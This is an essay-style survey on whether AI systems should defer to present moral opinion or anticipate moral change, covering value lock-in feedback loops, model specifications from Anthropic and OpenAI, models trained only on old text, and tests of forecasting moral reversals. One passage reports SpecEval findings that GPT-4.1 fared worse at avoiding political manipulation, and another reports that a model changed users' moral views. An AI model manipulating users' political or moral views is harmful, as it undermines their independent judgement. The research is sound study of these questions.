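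Kenward and Sinclair don't recommend building in more progressive values, because engineers would have no mandate to choose them. Engineers who copy prevailing norms can at least claim some democratic legitimacy. People also tend to resent do-gooders and distrust outsiders, so a moralising machine might strengthen the opinions it argued against. Kenward and Sinclair accept that the risk of machines locking in present values was hard to judge in 2021, because few machines were making moral decisions.

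They now seem to have been wrong that machines would be poor at moral persuasion. Their reason was that machines could offer arguments but not set a personal example or make sacrifices. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with a model programmed to favour deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Their average score for deontological inclination rose from −0.23 to 0.60, nearly one standard deviation, and was still 0.37 when measured again later. If effects of this size occur outside experiments, chatbots could speed up a moral reversal as well as slow one down.

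In a 2015 guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Regina Rini argued that people should be extremely confident in their moral attitudes before they risk limiting radical moral change through gene editing or the design of institutions. She also feared that people who benefit from existing power structures would control such tools, and that future people might resent having had their morals shaped for them. Both worries apply to an AI that entrenches the majority view, and also to one that promotes an expected future view, since some company would have to decide which forecast to trust.

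An AI that books class trips to the zoo but frankly discusses whether elephants should be kept there at least keeps the reformers' arguments in circulation. Its behaviour still isn't neutral, because booking trips for thousands of classes helps keep zoos profitable and school visits routine, and many of the teachers will never ask what it thinks.

### Evidence of feedback between models and users

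Lock-in would be more likely if models learned people's opinions, repeated them back and then learned from the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied this loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In their mathematical model, each person keeps gathering independent evidence about a question with a right answer. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group never reaches the truth if

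(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 2, so even fairly weak trust is enough for lock-in. Even a chatbot with millions of users may not exceed the limit, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If an AI treated all its users together as no more informative than one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

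In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions drawn from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about the middle of the scale to about 0.9, where 1 was the extreme. Feedback could therefore lock in a view the group didn't start with. But the simulated people were language models with instructions about how far to trust the authority, and real people also hear from friends and newspapers.

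The real conversations came from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times a new version of a model replaced an old one.

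That timing is suggestive, because most other influences on users change gradually. The results were less consistent on other measures. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. Variety of concepts is different from variety of opinion. If users all began arguing about abortion, their messages would contain fewer concepts even if they were evenly split.

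The evidence that a conversation with a model can change someone's moral outlook is considerably better than the evidence that a feedback loop is already narrowing a society's values.

### Reversibility and the cost of each mistake

Two kinds of mistake are possible in the zoo case. The AI can go along with something wrong, or it can obstruct something acceptable. Let p be the chance that the practice is wrong, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if it is, and C the cost of refusing to the people the AI is supposed to help. Refusing is worthwhile if

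p × H > C

With p at 44%, H has to be at least 2.3 times C. That is harder to meet than it looks, because H includes only the harm that the refusal itself would prevent, and cancelling one school trip does almost nothing for elephants. A million refusals would do more, but they would also amount to a national policy on zoos that most of the country opposes.

An AI needs much less confidence to mention the concern, because doing so has little downside. It needs much more to interfere, for example by cancelling other schools' bookings, because that prevents other people from acting on their own judgement, while declining to help leaves them free to go ahead.

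The outing is also easy to reverse, since next year's class can go somewhere else. Suppose instead that a city asks the AI to negotiate a 30-year contract for a new elephant house. The majority will probably turn against the practice before the contract ends, according to the forecast. The AI should tell the city this, and even officials who see nothing wrong with zoos would want to know. If the AI is working alone, it should get a person's approval before signing, and it could suggest a clause that lets the city end the contract early.

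For ordinary, reversible tasks, the best default therefore seems to be for an AI to act according to present moral agreement while discussing the question freely. This default is much less attractive when the possible harm is extreme. For example, an AI in a slave society shouldn't help catch people who have escaped, even if 80% of free adults approve and it is only 44% sure that slavery is wrong.

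An AI that freely shares its moral opinions could shift the majority view by itself, because it would give millions of people the same opinion. Presenting the range of views instead reduces that risk but withholds an assessment that might be useful. A reasonable compromise is for the AI to lead with the arguments, give its own view if someone asks, and be clear about how unsure it is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

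Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, in 2023, listed principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the version it published in January 2026, the company mostly prefers good judgement to fixed rules, a choice that Lawfare likens to Aristotle's ethics. A few absolute limits remain, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

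In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to approach ethical questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones, and to divide its confidence among different views instead of adopting a fixed framework. Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when thinking about ethics, but Anthropic wants it to have a very strong default towards acting in conventional, expected ways, and especially towards respecting norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and torture. If Claude's reasoning seriously conflicts with these norms, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Where Claude understands an ethical question better than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate argument to help them understand it better too.

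This is close to acting conventionally and discussing freely, except on the most divisive subjects, where Claude by default gives balanced information without volunteering an opinion. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one.

OpenAI relies more on neutrality. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. When asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, a model should by default describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should answer plainly when there is no real moral ambiguity, and it should clearly say that fundamental human rights violations are wrong, for example when a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal.

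OpenAI acknowledges that this neutrality may be controversial, because it can extend to things that some people find morally offensive. It explains that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". A business that builds a product on the model can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model argue against affirmative action. The quoted text dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't list a change to this rule.

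The two companies differ on whether a model should admit to having moral views. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, one answer OpenAI approves begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic would let Claude keep its opinion private without having to deny that it has one. The companies also encourage conventional behaviour in different ways. Anthropic asks for it directly, while OpenAI has its models follow a ranking of instructions, with its own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI also wants extra care over actions that are hard to reverse, which would apply to the elephant house contract.

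Neither company gives a percentage at which a question stops being contested, so it is unclear how either would classify a practice that 80% of people accept. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should also divide its attention among views according to how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them. These criteria can conflict. In 1780, weighting views by acceptance would have favoured defenders of the slave trade, and a company listing obvious wrongs then would probably have left slavery out. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a separate guideline that the model should not avoid controversial subjects, reasoning that a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

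Models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Other language models graded the responses, so some of the failures may be grading errors. All the models tested are now old.

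### How closely deployed models match public opinion

Models from several companies agree with ordinary moral verdicts most of the time. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict as the majority of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was 88%. But the annotators weren't a representative sample of any public.

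The study also compared the commonsense principles that people and models gave as reasons. It measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. The average was 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the leading models. Models therefore differ from people only slightly more than people differ from each other, but the leading models are much more alike. If one of them makes a moral mistake, a user who asks another for a second opinion may well get the same mistake.

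To test whether a model defers to the majority, researchers could tell it that most people disagree with its answer and see whether the answer changes. This would be a better test than checking whether the model agrees with the majority, since it could have reached the same verdict from the arguments.

Another problem is whose majority the models match. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared the answers of models built by Chinese companies with survey data, using a questionnaire on moral concerns such as loyalty and purity and 19 World Values Survey questions about actions such as divorce and euthanasia. It found that American values persisted in the models. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models described the world's moral views as more uniform and more liberal than surveys show. Its models included GPT-2, from 2019, so the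 result is weak evidence about current ones. The choice of model can matter even within one country. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged, and found that the models' moral judgements differed from one another.

Many such comparisons use national averages, which can hide the size of a majority. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) covers 1,357 combinations of country and topic and scores each from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable). A score of 0.6 could mean that 80% of people think something is always justifiable and 20% think it never is, or that everyone mildly approves. To defer to a majority without ignoring a minority, an AI needs data that distinguish between these cases.

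*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tests whether language models can estimate the whole spread of opinion in a country. Its prompts name a country and a year, such as Argentina in 2017, and ask how likely an adult there was to choose each point on a ten-point scale for whether homosexuality can be justified. The models were accurate about differences between countries but unreliable about change over time. ProgressGym, a set of tests built from historical texts, is one attempt to improve how models estimate such change. For now, a model that acted on the moral views it expects people to hold in the future would be relying on a kind of estimate that models make badly.

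## Experiments with language models that stand for past societies

If an AI predicts in 2026 which moral views will last, nobody can check its predictions for decades. Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on text written up to some earlier date, asking it which views would last, and comparing its answers with what happened. Several groups have built models that could be used this way, but none of the projects below has run that test on a moral reversal.

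### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to build language models that stand in for the people of different centuries. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts dating from 1221 to 2022. They then made 18 models, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, by further training versions of Llama 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, on each century's texts.

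The researchers measured a model's values by asking it 5,104 questions and reducing the answers to 19 numbers. One number, for example, reflects how much the answers favor loyalty to one's group, and another how strongly they avoid deceiving people. The researchers scored the similarity of two models by how closely their lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum score of 1.

The framework sets three tasks for an AI that moves through history a century at a time. In the first, the AI has to keep up with the values of the current century. In the second, it has to come close to the values of later centuries without seeing anything beyond the current one. In the third, the simulated people also learn from the AI's answers, and this two-way learning imitates the feedback that could lead to value lock-in.

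Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies, following and extrapolating. Both go through the same steps in each century:

1. The model for that century chooses between two answers to each question in a fixed questionnaire. Choosing the first answer counts as +1 and choosing the second as −1.
2. A follower trains on those choices. An extrapolator trains on the choices that people would make one or two centuries later if the trend continued.
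3. The researchers compare the AI's 19 numbers with those of the century models and move on to the next century.

Suppose people rejected an answer in the 17th century (−1) and preferred it in the 18th (+1). A straight line through the two points gives +3 for the 19th, so the extrapolator trains on that preference three times. In the paper's theorem, second-order extrapolation fits a parabola through the last three centuries and projects it two centuries ahead. For yes-or-no choices, this can give badly wrong predictions. If people rejected an answer in one century and preferred it in the next two, the parabola gives −5, a strong rejection. The paper also has another definition, under which the second-order method would fit a straight line, so it's unclear which version the researchers ran.

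They trained the AI with two common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a model directly towards the preferred answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the AI to score well. In each century the AI either continued from its state in the previous century or started afresh. The scores on the prediction task, out of a possible 45, were:

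| Strategy | DPO, continuing | DPO, starting afresh | RLHF, continuing | RLHF, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 31.7 | 31.3 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| First-order extrapolation | 31.3 | 31.0 | 5.1 | 27.2 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 30.1 | 29.8 | 18.1 | 29.5 |

With DPO, simply following did slightly better than trying to predict. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation did best, but this is weak evidence of foresight because repeated training sometimes left a model unable to answer questions. Those rounds scored zero, so a strategy could win by being more stable. Even the best extrapolation with RLHF scored lower than simply following with DPO. Qiu and colleagues, who had the resources to run only the smaller models, call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

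### Why the scores say little about foresight

The Llama models had already been trained on much modern text, including accounts of reforms that came after the periods they were meant to represent. The researchers also used a modern model to clean the historical texts and translate older language into modern English. The sample answers suggest that much of the modern outlook survived. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model answered that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopaedia than a medieval subject.

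Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their models could reflect historical value trends only to a limited extent. The models for all nine centuries were very similar on some groups of values, including the one based on moral foundations such as loyalty and purity. They suggest that basic morality may have been stable, but the models all started from Llama 3, so they might well resemble each other even if morality had changed a lot.

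Another problem is that the scoring gives more weight to similarity with later centuries, and the researchers call the result a measure of progress. An AI that held 21st-century values from the start would get full marks in every century without predicting anything. The researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. This is true in the sense that they didn't specify the correct values themselves, but their scoring uses the latest century's values as the standard.

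A step of one century is also too long for many important changes. The British campaign against the slave trade and slavery took 51 years, so it would fit inside a single step. Extrapolation can't introduce a new moral idea, because it can only continue trends in the answers to existing questions. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty for any method that learns moral change from data alone.

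### Models trained only on old text

A historically bounded model avoids ProgressGym's first problem because its makers train it from scratch on text written before a chosen date. The largest recent one is talkie, a "vintage" model of the world before 1931 that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text.

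In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a training cutoff of 1913. Nearly all of its 54 billion training tokens come from books in Harvard's library. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The range of cutoffs could make it especially useful for studying reversals, because researchers could see whether the models' predictions change as the cutoff gets closer to a reversal.

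These models are necessary because a modern model can't reliably exclude what it learned about later events. If GPT-6 is told to answer as an American in 1930 and predicts that segregation will end, it may just be reproducing its training data. Luo and colleagues make the same point about historical forecasting in general, where a model can appear to predict an outcome it has memorised.

### Looking for leaks

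Some text is newer than its catalogue date. A scanned book can contain a modern preface, and a library may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began. If a model learns about later events from such text, its predictions are not evidence of foresight.

The usual first check is to search the training text for words and dates from after the period it should cover. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched a collection of Polish texts up to 1918 for words such as "gestapo". Many apparent leaks were false alarms. For example, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and an encyclopaedia's "1989" was a scanning error for 1289. The search also missed modern texts that used no modern vocabulary. Kocur later found that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection was probably or possibly too recent, because of translations and late works from one source.

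In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a Chinese model whose training text stopped at 1840. The first cutoff failed completely because Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model could name an emperor's reign that began after 1840. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not checked for, and still found at least four books that were too recent.

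Researchers can also test the finished model by measuring how much a description of an event surprises it. The less probable the model finds the words, the higher the surprise:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

If a model gives a 50-byte sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the surprise is 60 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte. Luo and colleagues calculated surprise per byte for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Historically bounded models showed higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with short news items from the *New York Times*.

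This test can show that a model mostly lacks knowledge of a later period, but a few leaked books may go undetected because they hardly affect an average. Liu found later material by searching the texts, but none of his tests of the finished model revealed it.

Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by asking several models to explain particular events and say when they happened. The chat version of talkie correctly answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff and none of those about later events. When the year didn't have to be right, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. By the strict standard, the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2% and 0.1%. A very low score on later events is weak evidence against a leak when the model also fails on earlier ones. A model that can't answer questions about the Franco-Prussian War would probably fail on the Second World War too, even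 if text about it had leaked into the training data.

Some later information did leak into these models. TypewriterLM gave an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the researchers traced the answer to a volume of a long-running series that began before 1913. This leak would be especially damaging in a test of whether a model with a 1913 cutoff could foresee the end of legal segregation. In separate work, talkie correctly named the person who was US president in 1936, despite its 1930 cutoff.

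Modern values could enter these models even if modern facts do not. The chat version of talkie learned from old etiquette manuals and encyclopaedias, but a modern language model also judged its answers during training, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Those judgments may have slightly shifted the moral views talkie expresses. Luo and colleagues tried to limit this effect in TypewriterLM by restricting its training answers to words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the". They still warn that later social values may have entered the model, and that this would be hard to detect.

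### Time Machine Experiments

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used talkie to study whether exposing people today to the moral views of 1930 would weaken the common belief that people used to be more moral. They regard this belief as an illusion because repeated surveys show little sign of such a decline.

The researchers first needed moral questions that made sense in both periods. They started with about 420 survey questions, many of which Gallup had asked between the 1930s and the 1960s, and added 44 from the General Social Survey. Each question had to ask for a moral judgement, which ruled out one about whether smoking causes lung cancer. It also had to be answerable by a model with no information from after 1930, and the version shown to participants could contain no moral vocabulary. Forty-one questions met these requirements, and the researchers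 chose 12, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

The 12 questions covered:

- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- interracial marriage, premarital sex and same-sex relations
- the employment of an openly gay teacher
- the death penalty, spanking and police permits for guns

The General Social Survey questions are a poor sample of morality in general. They came from a list that favoured issues on which opinion had moved a lot, and talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 12. An estimate of the rate of moral change based on these questions would be much too high.

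The researchers also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls. Its verdicts matched the majority view on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would do at least as well 36% of the time, so the comparison gives almost no evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. The polls were also taken after the model's cutoff, some of them decades after, and opinion may have changed in between.

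The 240 participants, from the United States and Britain, each worked with either talkie or GPT-5.5. After a short conversation, they saw unfinished sentences, such as one about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both. They had to predict whether their model would call this good, bad or neither, and what reason it would give. Each participant answered four of the 12 questions, with up to three attempts at each and a score after every attempt. This task did not test whether they could predict how moral opinion would change.

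The researchers sampled the models' answers repeatedly. In 94 of 300 early attempts, GPT-5.5's answer took no side, so they forced it to choose. Talkie's output on interracial marriage included the objection that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

Before the task, both groups believed that people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.80 points in the talkie group and 0.61 in the GPT-5.5 group. Afterwards, the talkie group rated the present 0.07 points higher than the past, while the GPT-5.5 group still rated the past 0.54 points higher. The gap fell by 0.79 points more in the talkie group than in the GPT-5.5 group (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). Nearly all of this difference came from lower ratings of the past. In the talkie group, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49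 to 4.66, while ratings of people today hardly changed.

Participants scored 4.27 out of 5 at predicting talkie, slightly below their 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Their prediction scores were not clearly related to how much their view of the past changed. Talkie did little to make participants reconsider their own values, though one wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

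It is less clear that participants ended up with a more accurate picture of the past. They answered questions about kindness and honesty after seeing talkie's views on race, sex and women's work. A person can be kind to neighbours and oppose interracial marriage, so unpleasant views on marriage are limited evidence about kindness. Yakura and colleagues recognise this problem and also point out that participants knew which model came from 1930, that the models differed in size and style, and that the researchers measured the effect only minutes later.

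### How well models represent the past

A test of moral foresight needs a model that accurately represents its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions specify a point of view as well as a date. One asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922 if asked how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An answer from a colonial government report is wrong, although the report comes from roughly the right era.

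The researchers scored models in two ways and got nearly opposite results. The first method compared the probability each model assigned to the genuine historical answer with the probabilities it assigned to wrong or anachronistic ones. By this measure, talkie ranked first among the open models tested, but it picked the genuine answer only 39.5% of the time when filling gaps in texts and 24.9% of the time on questions that called for a longer passage or a line of dialogue.

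In the second test, models wrote their own answers. On the longer passages and dialogue, scored on a scale where genuine period answers average 90, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4, and the chat version of talkie 32.9. Talkie was also worse at sounding like a particular decade. Its style matched a date on average about 13 years later than the one requested, while GPT-6 Astra was usually within about four years.

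Modern models still tend to caricature the past. Their 19th-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time wouldn't, and the women are exaggeratedly pious. This would matter in a test of moral judgement, because a model that makes the past more uniform than it was will leave out the doubters and reformers. A caricature of 1770s Britain, for example, could easily miss the unease about slavery that was already common.

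Genuine texts have a related gap because they come mostly from an educated minority, which also limits studies of moral sentiment in old books. Underwood and colleagues added books by women, a formerly enslaved man and authors published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo, but they acknowledge that their test still reflects elite experience.

For now, the models that write most convincingly about the past have also been trained on text about what happened afterwards. Models trained only on text from before 1931 are much weaker, and they can catch up only so far because the supply of that text is fixed. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's developers expect to find more than a trillion tokens of it, which they think would be enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

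### What a test of foresight would show

None of this work has tested whether a model trained only on text from before a moral reversal can predict it. ProgressGym comes closest, but its models had already been trained on text about later periods. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past only as a direction for later research, and talkie's developers are interested in whether a model could predict inventions and scientific discoveries.

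A fair test would start with a list of moral views that were widely accepted in, say, 1930. Researchers would draw the list from laws and conduct books of the time, without regard to whether the views later changed, so it would include views that lasted, such as the condemnation of theft. They would then ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 how likely each view was to lose its majority by 2000.

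Researchers would need to ask a model separately whether it agrees with a view and whether it expects that view to prevail. We can't infer from Talkie's objection to interracial marriage what it would have predicted, because a segregationist in 1930 could have feared that his side would lose. A reformer could likewise have been right about segregation but wrongly expected it to last forever.

If the model did well, that would show that writing from 1930 contained usable signs of later changes in moral views. It would be some reason to think that today's writing also contains such signs and that a current AI could find them. It would be only one trial, though. Attitudes to race, sex and women's work changed in broadly the same direction, so a model could get many answers right just by expecting more individual freedom on every issue. The same guess would have been less accurate for the United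 States after 2021.

Accurately predicting that a moral view will spread also doesn't show that the view is right. In 1913 a capable forecaster might have predicted national Prohibition and the spread of compulsory sterilisation laws. Both predictions would have been correct for the next 20 years, but neither would have been a reason to support either policy. To do well on a test that ran until 2000, the forecaster would have had to predict that both policies would end. Success on such tests would therefore support using an AI's forecasts to decide which views to examine more closely, but not letting the AI act on the views it predicts.

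If the model did badly, the result would be harder to interpret, because the reversals might have been unforeseeable or the model might be too weak. Researchers could test this by asking it for other forecasts from the same period, for example about technology or population. If it did well on those and badly on moral change, there would be more reason to think moral change is hard to predict than to think the model is weak. Ranke-4B's range of cutoffs could also help, because a model with a 1946 cutoff ought to do better than one with a 1913 cutoff if signs of the reversals were accumulating.

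Even if a model of a past society clearly failed, the result might not apply to current AI. A model trained on text up to 1930 has no data on the civil rights movement or the change in opinion on homosexuality, whereas a current model can learn from both how such changes begin. What it learns could be misleading, though, because far more has been written about the campaigns that won than about those that failed.

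## How to test whether a model is calibrated about moral change

To handle moral change well, a model has to know what people think now, give sound probabilities that they will change their minds, and let those probabilities affect its advice and actions sensibly. A model could have one of these abilities without the others. It might know how many Americans condemn extramarital affairs but have no idea whether most still will in 2050. Or it might forecast opinion well but refuse to book zoo trips merely because it expects most people to turn against zoos.

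### Knowing what people think now

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured models' knowledge of public opinion by comparing their accuracy with that of small polls. A model is worth 20 respondents if its estimates of survey results are, on average, as accurate as a poll of 20 randomly chosen people. On 961 questions from seven survey programmes, the 16 models tested were worth between 6 and 23 respondents. When opinion is split 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses by about ten points, so even the best model could easily mistake a view with 65% support for a consensus.

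On 250 questions that pollsters asked after the models' training had ended, the models' estimates were as informative as 7 to 49 respondents. Most of these questions came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness outside the West when it compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models stereotyped non-Western populations, especially those in the Middle East.

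A second model is a poor check on the first. When the best model in Bang's study was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. A recent poll is much more useful. For 44 questions that a pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result alone was as informative as surveying 286 people. Designers who want a model to estimate present opinion accurately should therefore give it the latest surveys instead of relying on its training data.

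Models can also fill gaps in old surveys. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a system that combines a language model's representation of a question's wording with learned representations of each respondent and survey year. They trained it on 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey, hiding some questions in some years. The correlation between predicted and actual levels of agreement was above 0.98, and 74% of predictions were within five percentage points of the actual level. For questions left out of training entirely, the correlation fell to 0.68, and only 17.5% of predictions were that close.

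The correlation of 0.98 is little evidence that the system can predict change, because some views are far more popular than others. A forecaster who knew that one view had 90% support and another had 10% could get a high correlation by assuming that nothing ever changed. For hidden years that came after all the years in the training data for that question, the average error was 4.9 points. But the system had been trained on the same people's answers to other questions in the hidden year, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Simple trend lines did about as well on questions with at least two earlier surveys. The system was most useful for questions with only one earlier survey, where a trend line is impossible.

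### Forecasting opinion and events

Before asking models about the future, researchers can check whether the models know how opinion moved in the past. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compared four models' estimates with World Values Survey results from 40 countries. In the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the typical estimate captured only 45% to 68% of the actual change, depending on the model. Six other countries had turned back towards their earlier values, and the models together reproduced only four of 24 possible turns (six per model). These were changes of direction, not majorities changing sides, but a model that misses past turns will probably predict too few in the future.

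In *Beyond Static Snapshots*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) had models predict the most common answers of 51 American and Chinese demographic groups in the 2017 and 2018 surveys. The models received each group's previous answer and a summary of how recent events might have affected it. The best versions scored about 80%, but if four-fifths of the answers hadn't changed, copying the previous ones would have scored about as well. Pi and colleagues don't report that comparison. The models also came out years after the surveys, so their training data may have included the results.

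*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) comes closest to testing a forecast of moral change. Ghenis gave GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, the past percentages of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all", ending with 62% in 2021. It predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range of 66% to 72%. The actual figure was 55%, so repeating the 2021 figure would have halved the error. This is one question and an old model, but the forecast was wrong about the direction and much too confident. In a test over a longer period, with 16 questions, an older model predicted 2024 opinion from data up to 2010 and beat a no-change forecast, with an average error of 6.4 points against 9.2. However, its training data ran to 2021, so that data may already have included most of the change.

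Current systems are considerably better at forecasting events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions.

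This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, though the company has an interest in the reputation of human superforecasters. Second, many of the questions come from prediction markets, so forecasters can copy the market price, which they couldn't do for moral opinions in 2050. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten simply copying that price.

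None of these studies or benchmarks covers moral reversal directly. ForecastBench draws its other questions from data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. Skill at predicting those over weeks or months may not carry over to predicting changes in moral views over decades.

### Designing the test

Researchers could build a direct test from survey questions asked on known dates in many countries. They would include every moral question on which at least 70% of respondents took the same side in the two latest surveys, regardless of how opinion has moved since. They should also pay pollsters to ask about norms that existing surveys leave out because hardly anyone disputes them.

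Whoever runs the test has to decide in advance what counts as a reversal. For example, a view might count as reversed by the end of 2036 if most people who took a side rejected it in both of the last two surveys before then. The pollster and the wording would have to stay the same, and a question that changed would drop out of the test.

Each model would get the past results and, for every view, give separate probabilities of erosion, reversal and complete reversal over five, ten and twenty years. Researchers could catch some mistakes on the same day, such as a model giving a view a 10% chance of reversing but a 15% chance of reversing completely. Those probabilities are inconsistent because every complete reversal is also a reversal.

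Researchers should then compare the model's forecasts with simple ones: the same base rate for every view, no change, the past trend, and the argument-based method. The last three predict a level of support, which researchers have to convert into a probability. Suppose a view has 74% support and the errors of past ten-year no-change forecasts had a standard deviation of 12 points. The view would have to fall 24 points, or two standard deviations, to lose its majority. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 2%.

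### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a view will reverse and the outcome, which is 1 if the view reverses and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the view lasts and 0.64 (0.8²) if it reverses.

Suppose that 10% of views reverse. A forecaster who always says 10% will have an average score of

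0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0900

Someone who always says 5% will average

0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0925

The second forecaster underestimated the rate of reversal by half but scored almost the same as the first. As these results for 100 views show, identifying which views will reverse improves the score much more than estimating the overall rate correctly.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
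| 50% for every view | 0.2500 |
| 0% for every view | 0.1000 |
| 5% for every view | 0.0925 |
| 10% for every view | 0.0900 |
| 40% for 20 views, of which 8 reverse, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 reverse | 0.0675 |

The forecaster in the last row is as well calibrated as the one who always says 10%, but far more useful. A test should therefore report calibration separately from the overall score, by checking what share of views reversed among those given about a 5% chance of reversing, about a 20% chance, and so on.

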